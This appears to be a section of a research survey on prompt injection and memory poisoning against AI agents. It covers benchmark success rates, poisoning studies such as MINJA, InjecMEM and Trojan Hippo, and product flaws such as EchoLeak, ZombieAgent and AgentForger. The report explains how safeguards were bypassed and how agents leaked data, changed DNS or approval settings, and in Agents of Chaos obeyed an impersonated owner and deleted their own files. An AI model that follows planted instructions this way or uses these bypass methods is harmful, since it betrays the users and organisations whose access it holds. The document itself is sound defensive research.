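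GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different rates because the benchmark changed. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's comparison used 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. OpenAI's used 1,810 attacks. A difference of a few percentage points between two developers' cards may therefore reflect the choice of attacks, but the difference between 2% and 94% is far too large to explain that way. The December tracker also covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. iAfrica places Anthropic's models close behind the two Gemini models on prompt injection.

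An average over scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. If attacks on a model succeeded 56% of the time in one of 28 scenarios and never in the others, the average success rate would be 2.0%. A company that used the model in a setting like that one could face a much higher rate than the average.

The people who wrote the replayed attacks knew the conversation and the harmful action each attack was meant for, but they did not develop the attacks against the newest models. Gray Swan also shares competition data with developers to help them improve their models, so new models may resist these attacks better than they would resist fresh ones.

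Results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how much the type of attack can matter. On the replay benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, an automated attacker that adapts to its target succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The two tests also differ in their settings, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

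OpenAI's automated tests have a similar limitation. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections per query, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI uses the same approach to train its models to resist. High scores show that the training worked against this kind of attack, but they are weaker evidence that the models would resist what an inventive stranger might write.

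Safeguards are checks outside the model. Those Anthropic tested with Claude Opus 5 in a browser examine what the model reads for signs of injection and review risky actions before the agent takes them. The Space Lab reports an attack success rate of 3.70% without safeguards and no successes in 129 scenarios with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successes with safeguards. If the 129 scenarios were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

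Safeguards helped less when an earlier model faced repeated attacks. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the chance that an attack would succeed within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

A reader also has to check whether the product they use has the safeguards that were in the test. Anthropic's browser result applies to an agent with Anthropic's safeguards. If the support assistant's vendor uses the same model in its own software, that software may have different safeguards or none, and the rate measured without safeguards would be the better guide.

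### The tests side by side

| Study | Where the attacker writes | What the attacker knows | Feedback from the target | Tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Part of one outside item | Conversation, harmful action, tools used | After every attempt | About 585 per entrant on average | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Evtimov and colleagues | Posts and comments | The user's task, in one version | None | One fixed text per test | 16% to 86% started, 0% to 17% completed |
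| Syros and colleagues | Posts, messages, own website | The agent's behaviour on a known task | Detailed, from a local copy | Repeated rehearsal | 86.7% completed on goals shared with WASP |
| Schneier on Security, Claude Opus 5 | Part of one outside item | As in the competition | None during replay | 15 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Part of one outside item | As in the competition | None during replay | 15 | 8.5%, with safeguards |
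| iAfrica, Gemini 4 Argon | Outside content | Knowledge built into the benchmark's attacks | Not reported | 15 | 2.3% |
| Willison, Claude Opus 4.6 | Emails | That an agent reads the mail and holds a secret | Not reported | 6,000 in total | No leaks |

The competition's rates cannot be compared with the three 15-attempt results, even though two of those results come from replaying attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The competition counts every failed experiment once, while the replays use attacks that have already worked somewhere and allow 15 attempts. The rows for Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also do not give a reliable ranking, because the attack sets and safeguards differ.

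The WASP and MUZZLE completion rates are comparable only on the goals they share, where WASP's templates reached 20%. WASP's range of 0% to 17% comes from its own agents and its full set of goals. Neither study's rates are comparable with the competition's, because the competition used different models and mostly required the attack to stay hidden.

The email test gives the attacker the most realistic write access for the support inbox, but it involved one agent and one secret, which the agent had explicit rules against revealing. Its result cannot be compared with the 78.6% for the same model, which came from attacks on a graphical interface with up to 200 tries per target.

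## Persistent memory: from direct write access to planted documents

The success rates in the previous section cover only the conversation in which an agent reads the attacker's text. Many agents also have persistent memory, a store from which they recall material in later sessions. A stranger's email that changes what the support assistant remembers may affect replies it writes weeks later. The earliest experiments on this attack gave the attacker write access to the store. In later ones, the attacker needed only an ordinary user's account, and in the most recent, the attacker needs only a document that the victim's agent reads.

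### How an agent writes, stores and recalls

A language model keeps nothing between sessions, so the software around it has to save material and put some of it back into the context later. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this with two operations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ) and cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Mₜ is the memory store after session t, and τₜ is the record of that session, including the request, the tool calls and their results. The operation U processes τₜ and writes to the store. When the user makes a new request xₜ, the operation ρ retrieves the memories cₜ that go into the context with it. Because τₜ includes tool results, U also processes any email from a stranger that the agent reads during the session.

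Products differ in what they write and retrieve. Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant with four kinds of memory.

| Memory | What the software stores | What it recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The conversation history, minus the oldest part once the context is full | Everything still in the window |
| Searchable history | Conversations cut into chunks of 512 characters | The eight chunks closest to the user's message |
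| Explicit list | Items that the model saves with a memory tool | The whole list, every time |
| Extracted facts | Short facts that a second model draws from each exchange and reconciles with older ones | The ten closest facts |

Das and colleagues point out that recalled memories enter the system prompt, which models treat as more authoritative than tool output. A sentence from a stranger's email can therefore reappear later looking like part of the agent's instructions.

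*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent writes the planted content to memory, retrieves it for a later request and then uses it.

### Direct write access

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker the most access. The attacker can add records to the store, examine the embedding model used to search it, and insert a chosen trigger phrase into the user's request. Each record pairs a past request with a solution, which the agent treats as an example to follow. The attacker tunes the trigger so that any request containing it has an embedding close to those of the poisoned records and far from those of ordinary requests. Requests without the trigger still retrieve normal records, so the agent handles them as usual.

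The researchers tested agents for driving, question answering and health records. Triggered requests retrieved only poisoned records in 82% of cases, and the attack achieved its final effect, such as a collision, in 63%. The health agent's memory originally held just four records. Almost every comparison attack worked well against such a small store, so the researchers added 700 records to make the test harder.

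Chen and colleagues justify the write access by noting that some agents search unverified public sources, such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. That is reasonable for a public knowledge base but not for the support assistant's private memory. The trigger is an even larger obstacle for an attacker who can't influence what an employee types.

Some recent work still assumes write access. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) forge records of an agent's past reasoning, for example a note that earlier software has validated a batch of patient data. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of trials against undefended agents. The researchers suggest that an attacker could get write access through a compromised plugin, a shared store or an insider. Their attacker also labels each forged record as verified and as written by the agent, whereas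 the sender of an email doesn't normally control such labels.

### Ordinary conversation with a shared memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs neither write access nor a trigger. The attacker is a regular user who sends requests and reads the answers. This is a user-level adversary in Kim and colleagues' classification, and an outsider only if anyone can open an account. The attack also requires all users to share one memory.

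The attacker has to get the agent itself to write the poisoned record. For example, the attacker may want a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data.

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B.
2. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning, and the software stores the question and the reasoning together.
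3. The attacker asks again with less and less of the explanation. The agent now retrieves its own earlier records as examples, so it keeps making the false connection.
4. Eventually the store contains an ordinary question about patient A paired with reasoning that leads to patient B. When a clinician asks something similar, the agent retrieves this record and may follow it.

Dong, Xu and colleagues tested three agents that handled health records, online shopping and general questions. For each target, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless requests from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced a poisoned record, and 76.8% of the victims' later questions led to the false reasoning. This attack success rate ranged from 57.0% for swapping patients in one hospital database to 98.9% for swapping products in a shop. The often-quoted figures of over 95%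 for injection and over 70% for attack success on most datasets come from an earlier version of the study.

The health agent started with four legitimate records, and the other two agents started with none.

### MINJA with legitimate memories in place

In January 2026, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* re-examined MINJA on a health-records agent. The researchers varied how many legitimate records were in memory at the start, how many attack prompts the agent received, and how many memories it retrieved for each question. Four of the six legitimate records were general health questions, and two concerned the victim patient.

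| Legitimate records | Attack prompts | Memories retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six records were enough to stop most attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, the injection rate fell from 100% to about 27%. With Llama, it stayed close to 100%, but the model followed the legitimate examples instead of the poisoned ones.

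The agent chose memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. By this measure, a new question about the victim patient is closer to a stored legitimate question about that patient than to the attacker's longer text, so sending more attack prompts made little difference. Retrieving ten memories helped the attacker, probably because the store held only ten records, six legitimate and four poisoned.

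The re-examination is too small to give a general success rate for MINJA. It used one pair of patients and one question, with 50 wordings of the attack. The attacker also sent only two or four prompts, far fewer than in the original study. The researchers expect the attack to be much harder in a hospital system with millions of records, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the total number of records from the effect of the number that resemble the victim's question.

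The original study suggests that resemblance matters more. When Dong, Xu and colleagues raised the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, while the rate for swapping shop products barely changed, from 98.9% to 97.8%. They suggest that harmless records could easily displace the poisoned ones in the hospital case because the questions were short and similar in structure.

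### A single message

MINJA takes several rounds of conversation, which *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces to one message. The attacker doesn't know how the memory system works internally, but the paper first assumes white-box access to the language model, so that the experiment measures weaknesses in the memory rather than the difficulty of attacking an unknown model.

The message has two parts. One mentions many aspects of a topic, such as symptoms and treatments, so that later questions on that topic retrieve the message. The other is a short string that the attacker tunes, using the model's gradients, to make the model give a fixed answer wherever the string appears in a long context.

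With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a memory system called MemoryOS, the planted record entered the model's context for 46.5% of questions on the topic. The model gave the attacker's answer in 76.6% of those cases, or 35.6% of all questions on the topic. With another memory system, the overall rate was 18.1%. The record's retrieval rate fell from 61.4% for the first question on the topic to 35.4% over the first 50.

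White-box access was important to these results. Three existing attacks tested for comparison never produced the target answer. The tuned string failed completely on the 3-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of the same model, though it worked in 75.6% of cases on a fine-tuned copy of the original. Tuning it on two model sizes at once raised the success rate on the 14-billion-parameter version to 64.2%. White-box access is a realistic assumption for an agent built on an open model such as this one, but not for an agent that runs on a closed model.

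Tian and colleagues designed the attack for memory systems that keep the original wording. A system that rewrites conversations as short facts might destroy the tuned string. They also give an example in which a compromised tool returns an email containing the string. A stranger might do the same by sending a real email, but the reported success rates come from messages typed to the agent.

### A document that the victim's agent reads

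Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied an attacker who has no account, cannot talk to the agent, and controls only outside content, such as a document, web page, email or code repository. When the user asks their assistant to process this content, the assistant saves a false memory about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. They call this sleeper memory poisoning, because the memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

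The attack doesn't need shared memory because the victim's own assistant writes to the memory. Giving each user a separate memory is an obvious precaution against MINJA, but it would not stop this attack.

To prepare the attack, the researchers used one language model to propose a reusable text template and another to explain why failed attempts had not saved a memory. They then chose the template that worked best on assistants they had not used in the search. They also reworded the false memories to make them more similar to questions the user might later ask.

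The main test combined documents from 15 sources with 700 false memories, 500 meant to influence what the assistant says and 200 meant to influence what it does with tools. The first two columns of figures below show how often models that manage their own memory saved the false memory. The last column shows how often the false memory affected a related task once it was in the context.

| Model | Saved, meant to influence speech | Saved, meant to influence actions | Influenced a related action |
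|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude resisted mainly by not saving the memory, but once the memory was in place, Claude acted on it in most related tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that such a memory looks like a useful preference, so a model can follow it while appearing to do what the user asked.

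The attack succeeded end to end, from the document to the final action, in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks, depending on the model, but in at most 5.0% of unrelated ones. These rates apply only when the assistant has been given the document, so they don't account for the chance that a user never opens it.

The researchers also selected attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These results show that the attack also works on real products, but they are not general success rates because of how the attacks were selected.

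### An email that waits for a sensitive topic

In Trojan Hippo, an attack by Das and colleagues, a single email plants a memory that stays inactive until the user mentions a sensitive topic, such as tax or health. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. A stranger can therefore obtain information that didn't exist when they wrote the email, such as an income figure the user mentions months later.

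The attacker knows the product as well as someone who has bought a copy. An automated search rewrites the email on a training copy for up to 40 rounds, with eight variants per round. The researchers then test the best version on new cases. The only feedback the attacker gets from the victim is the stolen data.

The table gives success rates after 100 harmless sessions. Each rate is based on 60 runs. An attack counted as successful only if the email to the attacker contained all the personal information in the user's message.

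| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% |
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% |
| Extracted facts | 80% | 85% |
| Searchable history | 85% | 80% |
| Sliding window | 100% | 60% |

These rates are less stable than they look. When Das and colleagues shuffled the harmless sessions over 20 trials, the success rate for the searchable history had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.

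In tests with Gemini, a defence that stores only what the user has typed reduced the attack's success rate to between 5% and 10% for the three kinds of memory it can protect. This supports the view that the attacker's text gets in through stored tool results and the assistant's own replies. The defence also made the assistant forget most of its own earlier suggestions. With a searchable history, the assistant's success rate on tasks that relied on those suggestions fell from 95% to 25%.

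### Which assumptions did the work

In MINJA, the attacker reaches the victim through shared memory. The planted-document attacks don't need shared memory, but it could make them worse. If every employee's conversations with the support assistant feed one store, a memory planted through one employee's session could affect everyone else's sessions.

An empty store helps the attacker because no other records compete with the planted one for retrieval. *MEMSAD* (2026) tested three of these attacks with 1,000 memories in the store. The larger store weakened MINJA by a factor of 4.6 and InjecMEM by 7.1, but AgentPoison's trigger retrieved the poisoned records every time. A full store therefore gives little protection if the attacker can control the wording of the later request.

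An outsider can't control that wording, but can choose a subject that the user is likely to raise. This may explain why Trojan Hippo survived 100 sessions. Those sessions avoided sensitive topics, so they added few memories that would compete with the planted one when the user mentioned tax. An accountant's AI assistant, with hundreds of memories about tax, might be a harder target.

A planted memory can also be general enough to affect tasks on almost any subject. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, stored instructions to prefer a particular tool, and agents then chose that tool in 97.2% to 100% of later tasks. Their attacker is "external" but plants the instruction through ordinary interactions with the agent, so these rates show how strongly a stored preference can influence an agent, not how easily a stranger could plant one by email.

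### What persistence gives an outsider

Persistence partly makes up for the stranger's lack of feedback by giving one message many chances to take effect.

Yang and colleagues measured the benefit by adding malicious text to a single tool result and then giving the agent 4 to 59 more tasks. The attacker's goals included sending an email and transferring $10. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, each already containing about 48 conversations.

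| Memory system | Success in the session that read the text | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 20.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |
| A-MEM | 8.1% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Mem0 | 12.9% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 3.2% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |

In four of the five systems, the text was more likely to work in some later session than in the one where the system first read it. Letta was the exception only because of the earlier conversations. Without them, the text affected about 15% of later tasks.

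The later successes tended to cluster in the same runs. If each task with Memora had independently had a 5.3% chance of being affected, about 59% of runs would have had at least one success, but only 45% did. One reason may be that the planted text can spread. When an agent acts on a planted memory, the software may save that action as a new memory. In another of Yang and colleagues' tests, which used a stronger attack and A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved malicious content retrieved at least one of these later copies.

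For an outsider, the chance that a planted memory changes the agent's behaviour at least once is roughly

r × w × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ],

where r is the chance that the agent reads the message, w the chance that it then saves the planted content, q the chance that a later task retrieves and follows it, and n the number of later tasks. The formula treats those tasks as independent.

With invented values of r = 0.1 (as before), w = 0.5, q = 0.02 and n = 50, the result is about 0.032, roughly six times the 0.005 chance in the earlier example that the same message would change the assistant's behaviour in a single conversation. However many tasks follow, the chance can't exceed r × w, which is 0.05 here, because the later tasks all depend on the agent having read and saved the same message. To get past that limit, the stranger has to send more messages, without knowing whether an earlier one is already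 in memory.

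## How influence becomes harm through the agent's own permissions

A stranger who has changed what the support assistant does, in one conversation or through its memory, still has no permissions of their own in the company's systems. The harm depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. If it can read contracts and send email, the stranger can in effect do both while the assistant follows the planted text. These permissions affect e in the formula p = r × c × e, where e is the chance that the changed behaviour does harm.

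The agent's permissions limit the harm an attacker can do, however skilled the attacker is. Researchers at Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), consider a browser assistant low risk if it can only summarise, but a high-impact target if it can send email, run commands or make payments.

### The conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

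- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads untrusted content;
- it can communicate with the outside.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief lists the same three conditions. The attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted content through which to influence the agent, and a way to get the data out. A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read issues filed by anyone, read the user's private code, and put what it found into a public pull request.

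The ability to send data out is the easiest condition to overlook. Willison counts any web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link the user might click. An agent without an email tool may therefore still meet this condition. The support assistant meets it more obviously, because its job is to reply to strangers.

The three conditions make theft possible but not certain. Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets all three. Whether that is still true depends on c, the chance that the planted text works on the model. In the live test described earlier, 6,000 emails failed to get a secret out of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6.

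Vendors have usually responded to reports of such attacks by blocking the route the stolen data takes out of the system, according to Willison. This is quick and can stop a particular theft completely, but planted text can still influence the model as easily as before. The fix also doesn't protect users who combine tools from different suppliers, since no single vendor controls the combination.

### Harm that needs no way out

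An agent can cause harm without sending the attacker anything, for example by deleting a file, placing an order, changing a setting or making a wrong decision. This requires only untrusted content and an agent with permission to act. In the refund dispute described earlier, the harm occurs when the agent pays the buyer too much.

Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes an attack that the security company Zenity presented in August 2026. The researchers asked the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. The newsletter's page contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them by opening the user's logged-in WhatsApp session and sending the same message to every contact. The message invited the contacts to sign up too, so the attack could spread. The agent used WhatsApp just as the user could have, so WhatsApp itself had no flaw.

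An agent that changes a setting can also open a new route for data to leave. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports a demonstration by Tenet Security, also from August. An outsider sends a suspicious request to a company's website, and the firewall blocks it and logs its text. When an analyst later asks a coding agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the text and changes the company's DNS records, which determine where its web and email traffic goes. The attacker could then receive the company's mail without having to ask the agent for it.

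Anyone can send a web request, so this attacker needs no privileges, and the firewall delivers the text in normal operation. The attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code, set up as the firewall's supplier, Cloudflare, recommends. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. The article's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable goes well beyond this evidence. It gives the shares of those companies that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%), but the Cloudflare attack also requires an agent that reads the logs and has permission to change DNS records, and the number of companies with such an agent is unknown.

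### Four cases compared

EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and AgentForger were flaws in commercial products. *Agents of Chaos* was an experiment in which people interacted with agents they did not own. Its column below covers the case where a participant posed as an agent's owner.

| | EchoLeak | ZombieAgent | AgentForger | *Agents of Chaos* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider could do | Email an employee | Email the victim or share a file | Send a link | Message the agent on Discord |
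| What they had to know | That the company used Copilot, and how Copilot filtered its answers | That the victim had connected an account to ChatGPT, and how ChatGPT treated web addresses | How the page for building agents used its web address | The owner's display name |
| What the victim had to do | Ask Copilot about a related subject | Ask ChatGPT to do something with email, or give it the file | Click the link while signed in | Nothing |
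| Which permission the attacker borrowed | Reading the employee's mail and files | Reading connected accounts, opening web pages, writing to memory | Building agents and using connected accounts | Changing the agent's own files |
| What changed afterwards | Microsoft fixed the service in May 2025 | OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025 | OpenAI removed part of the web address in June 2026 | The researchers suggested a better identity check |

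### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an outsider could exploit with one email, as Reddy and Gujral describe. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, including email, files and chat history. It could not send email, so the researchers who found the flaw, at Aim Labs, had to construct a way out. They got past four safeguards:

1. Microsoft's filter for planted commands let the email through because it read like a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI.
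2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but failed to recognise one way of writing them.
3. The user would normally have to click a link. An image needs no click, because the program that displays the answer fetches it automatically. The image's address contained the stolen data.
4. The browser loaded images only from approved sites. One approved site, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch other addresses on request, and so passed the data on.

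The attacker therefore used both Copilot's permission to read the employee's data and the browser's trust in a Microsoft service. A list of Copilot's tools would have shown only the read permission.

Someone with their own Copilot subscription could have studied the filters and the approved sites, but the search system was less visible. Ravia writes that Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so could not tune the email to that model.

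The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two CVSS scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft scored the flaw higher because it judged that the damage extended beyond the flawed component and that the attacker could alter some data. Both scores are for an attack that requires no privileges and no user interaction.

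"Privileges required: none" describes only the attacker's privileges, not Copilot's, which determined how much the attacker could steal. If the attacker had needed an ordinary user's account, with everything else the same, the CVSS formula would give 8.5 and 6.5. The scores therefore fall by a point or less when the pool of possible attackers shrinks from anyone with an email address to people with an account.

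"User interaction: none" likewise does not record that the employee had to ask Copilot something before the attack could work.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of external emails. Those options lower r, because an email that never enters the context cannot influence the answer, but they also prevent Copilot from helping with that email.

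### ZombieAgent

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes attacks on ChatGPT that used its connectors, which give it access to a user's accounts at services such as Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive. In the email version, when the victim asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, it read the inbox, followed the instructions in the attacker's email and sent out private data before the victim saw an answer. The attacker did not need to predict the exact request, because any task that involved reading the inbox would work.

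Radware's attack got data out by a new route after OpenAI had restricted an earlier one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the earlier attack, ShadowLeak, in which ChatGPT's research agent opened a web address containing the stolen data. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from altering the web addresses it received. Radware's attack used ready-made addresses instead, and ChatGPT's choice of which ones to open conveyed the data, much as a website can infer a user's question from the links an agent follows. The attack was still possible because OpenAI had blocked only one way out and left the other two conditions in place.

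ChatGPT also had rules to keep its memory separate from outside accounts. Once a chat had used a connector to such an account, it could not use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address recalled from memory. But Radware found that a chat could still use memory first and a connector afterwards. If the victim gave ChatGPT a file from the attacker, the file could plant a rule in memory that made ChatGPT read an email from the attacker before every answer.

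An outsider can do more with this than with the planted memories described in the previous section. A false memory normally stays as the attacker wrote it, but a memory that points to an email lets the attacker supply text from outside the memory store. However, this attack requires more of the victim, who has to give the file to ChatGPT once.

Radware also showed that an attack can cause harm without sending data out. Its researchers changed the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led to misleading medical advice. In another version of the attack, ChatGPT collected addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same email to each of them.

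Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, nearly 12 weeks later. Radware's timeline lists a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but not the number of attempts. The report does not describe the fix, so it's unclear whether OpenAI blocked only this route for sending data out or also changed how ChatGPT treats text in emails.

### AgentForger

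In June 2026, researchers at the security company Zenity Labs reported a flaw in OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which lets employees build agents by describing what they want. The page for building an agent accepted a prompt in its web address and ran it as soon as the page opened. An attacker could put a prompt into a link to OpenAI's genuine site and email it to an employee. The attack needed only one click if the employee was signed in, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected an account such as Outlook or Slack.

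In the demonstration, the prompt had the page create an agent, attach the connected accounts to it and publish it. The prompt also had the approval setting for Outlook changed from "Always ask" to "Never ask", and the agent scheduled to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked for emails from the attacker, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results. No new permission request appeared, because the employee had already authorised the accounts.

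AgentForger put the attacker's prompt in the place reserved for the employee's own request, so even a model that ignored every command in outside data would have followed it. Zenity classifies the attack as cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link makes a signed-in person's browser send a request the person did not intend. Such a request usually performs one action, but this one created an agent that could perform many more and was instructed to obey the attacker.

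A second report by Zenity Labs shows what an attacker could do with an agent's permissions. The agent mapped the company's staff and projects, and found a term sheet for an acquisition, a file of employees' pay and a password in Slack. It sent colleagues a Teams message with a link to a fake login page. Zenity also tested a request to approve a wire transfer of $242,500. The tests don't show whether real colleagues would have entered their passwords or paid.

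On the CVSS scale, this attacker would need no privileges either, but the click would count as user interaction. OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after the report. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that OpenAI removed the part of the web address that carried the prompt. This stopped attackers from delivering a prompt through the link, whereas OpenAI's earlier rule about altering web addresses had only restricted one way of sending data out.

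### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents and invited 20 AI researchers to probe them for two weeks. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had an email account, memory files and access to the chat service Discord. It could run commands on its machine and rewrite its own operating instructions. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

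Each agent had an owner with administrative control. Non-owners could talk to the agent but had no authority over it. Many of them could message the agents on a private Discord server, which makes them user-level adversaries in Kim and colleagues' classification. Others had no connection with the laboratory, and the owners had never mentioned them to the agents. The results therefore apply best to an agent that strangers can message directly, and less well to the support assistant, which only reads strangers' mail.

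In the identity test, a non-owner asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the request to its owner. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to the owner's and tried again in two places.

| Where the non-owner wrote | What Ash relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same channel | The account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name | Ash detected the false name and refused |
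| A new private channel | The display name and the tone of the conversation | Ash accepted the non-owner as its owner |

In the private channel, Ash could not access the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded there. It began to comply with a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and accepted new instructions that gave the non-owner administrative access. None of these steps required any action by the owner.

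Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions so the agent can check it in every channel. That would help on Discord, but other channels may have no fixed identifier. An email address could substitute, but senders can forge addresses unless the mail system checks them.

Several researchers had tried to pass as the owner before one succeeded. The study was meant to show that such failures can happen, and it gives no failure rates. Readers can't calculate a rate from the cases it describes because it leaves out some unsuccessful attempts.

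The agents were better at refusing requests that looked like attacks. One rejected commands hidden in an image, commands in coded text and false administrator tags, across more than 14 variations. But an agent that had refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email then forwarded the whole email, including that number, a bank account number and medical details. Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that were unrelated to that person. Both disclosures required only a request that seemed ordinary, with no disguised text.

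In another case, a non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules in an online document and save a link to the document in its memory. The non-owner later edited the document, and Ash followed the new rules, including one that led it to remove people from the Discord server. As in ZombieAgent, the stored memory pointed to text that the attacker controlled.

Overloading an agent's mail server was a simpler way to do harm. It took about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each. A stranger could have sent them, and the attack did not require the model to misread anything.

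### Demonstrations and attacks with victims

None of the four cases is known to have had a victim outside the tests. GCVE's entry for EchoLeak shows that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none". Radware and Zenity describe what their own researchers did. The damage in *Agents of Chaos* was real but mostly limited to the participants and their agents.

OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that data thefts occurred before the fix. The claim comes from an AI-generated summary, and Radware's own report describes only demonstrations, so the summary probably misreports a demonstration as an attack.

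A lack of known victims is weak evidence that nobody used these flaws. An employee hit by EchoLeak would have seen what looked like a broken image. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent the request that carried the data, so the victim's company might have found no trace in its own records. The vendors can search for such attacks much more easily than their customers can.

The cases from August to December 2026 include both demonstrations and attempts on real users. In the demonstration reported by TechRadar, Salt Labs emailed disguised code to the agent Manus, which decoded and ran it on a server. The code was harmless, and the flaw has since been patched. The demonstrations against Atlas and Cloudflare's customers had no reported victims either.

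The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a December incident involving a developer's agent. The agent was making ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official tool when the service began returning errors that contained a request to the agent for the user's login name and internet address, and for the agent's model, task, instructions and tools. An outsider would look for much of this information during reconnaissance.

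Alibaba Cloud said that the text was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop returning such measures as prompts. The developer supplied nothing, and no agent is known to have complied. The company was also not a typical outsider, because the user had chosen its service and the agent had to read its responses. The case shows that a legitimate supplier can put instructions into an agent's context, but it does not show that anyone lost data.

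The fraudulent payment site that Zscaler found in the summer was a real attempt at theft. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the criminal's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested, so those payments are not evidence that any victim's agent had paid.

### When approval prompts help

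An approval prompt asks a person to confirm an action before the agent carries it out. It multiplies e by a, the share of harmful requests that the person approves. In the earlier example, where p was 0.002, a user who approves one in ten harmful requests lowers p to 0.0002, while one who approves nine in ten lowers it only to 0.0018. None of the studies discussed here measures a.

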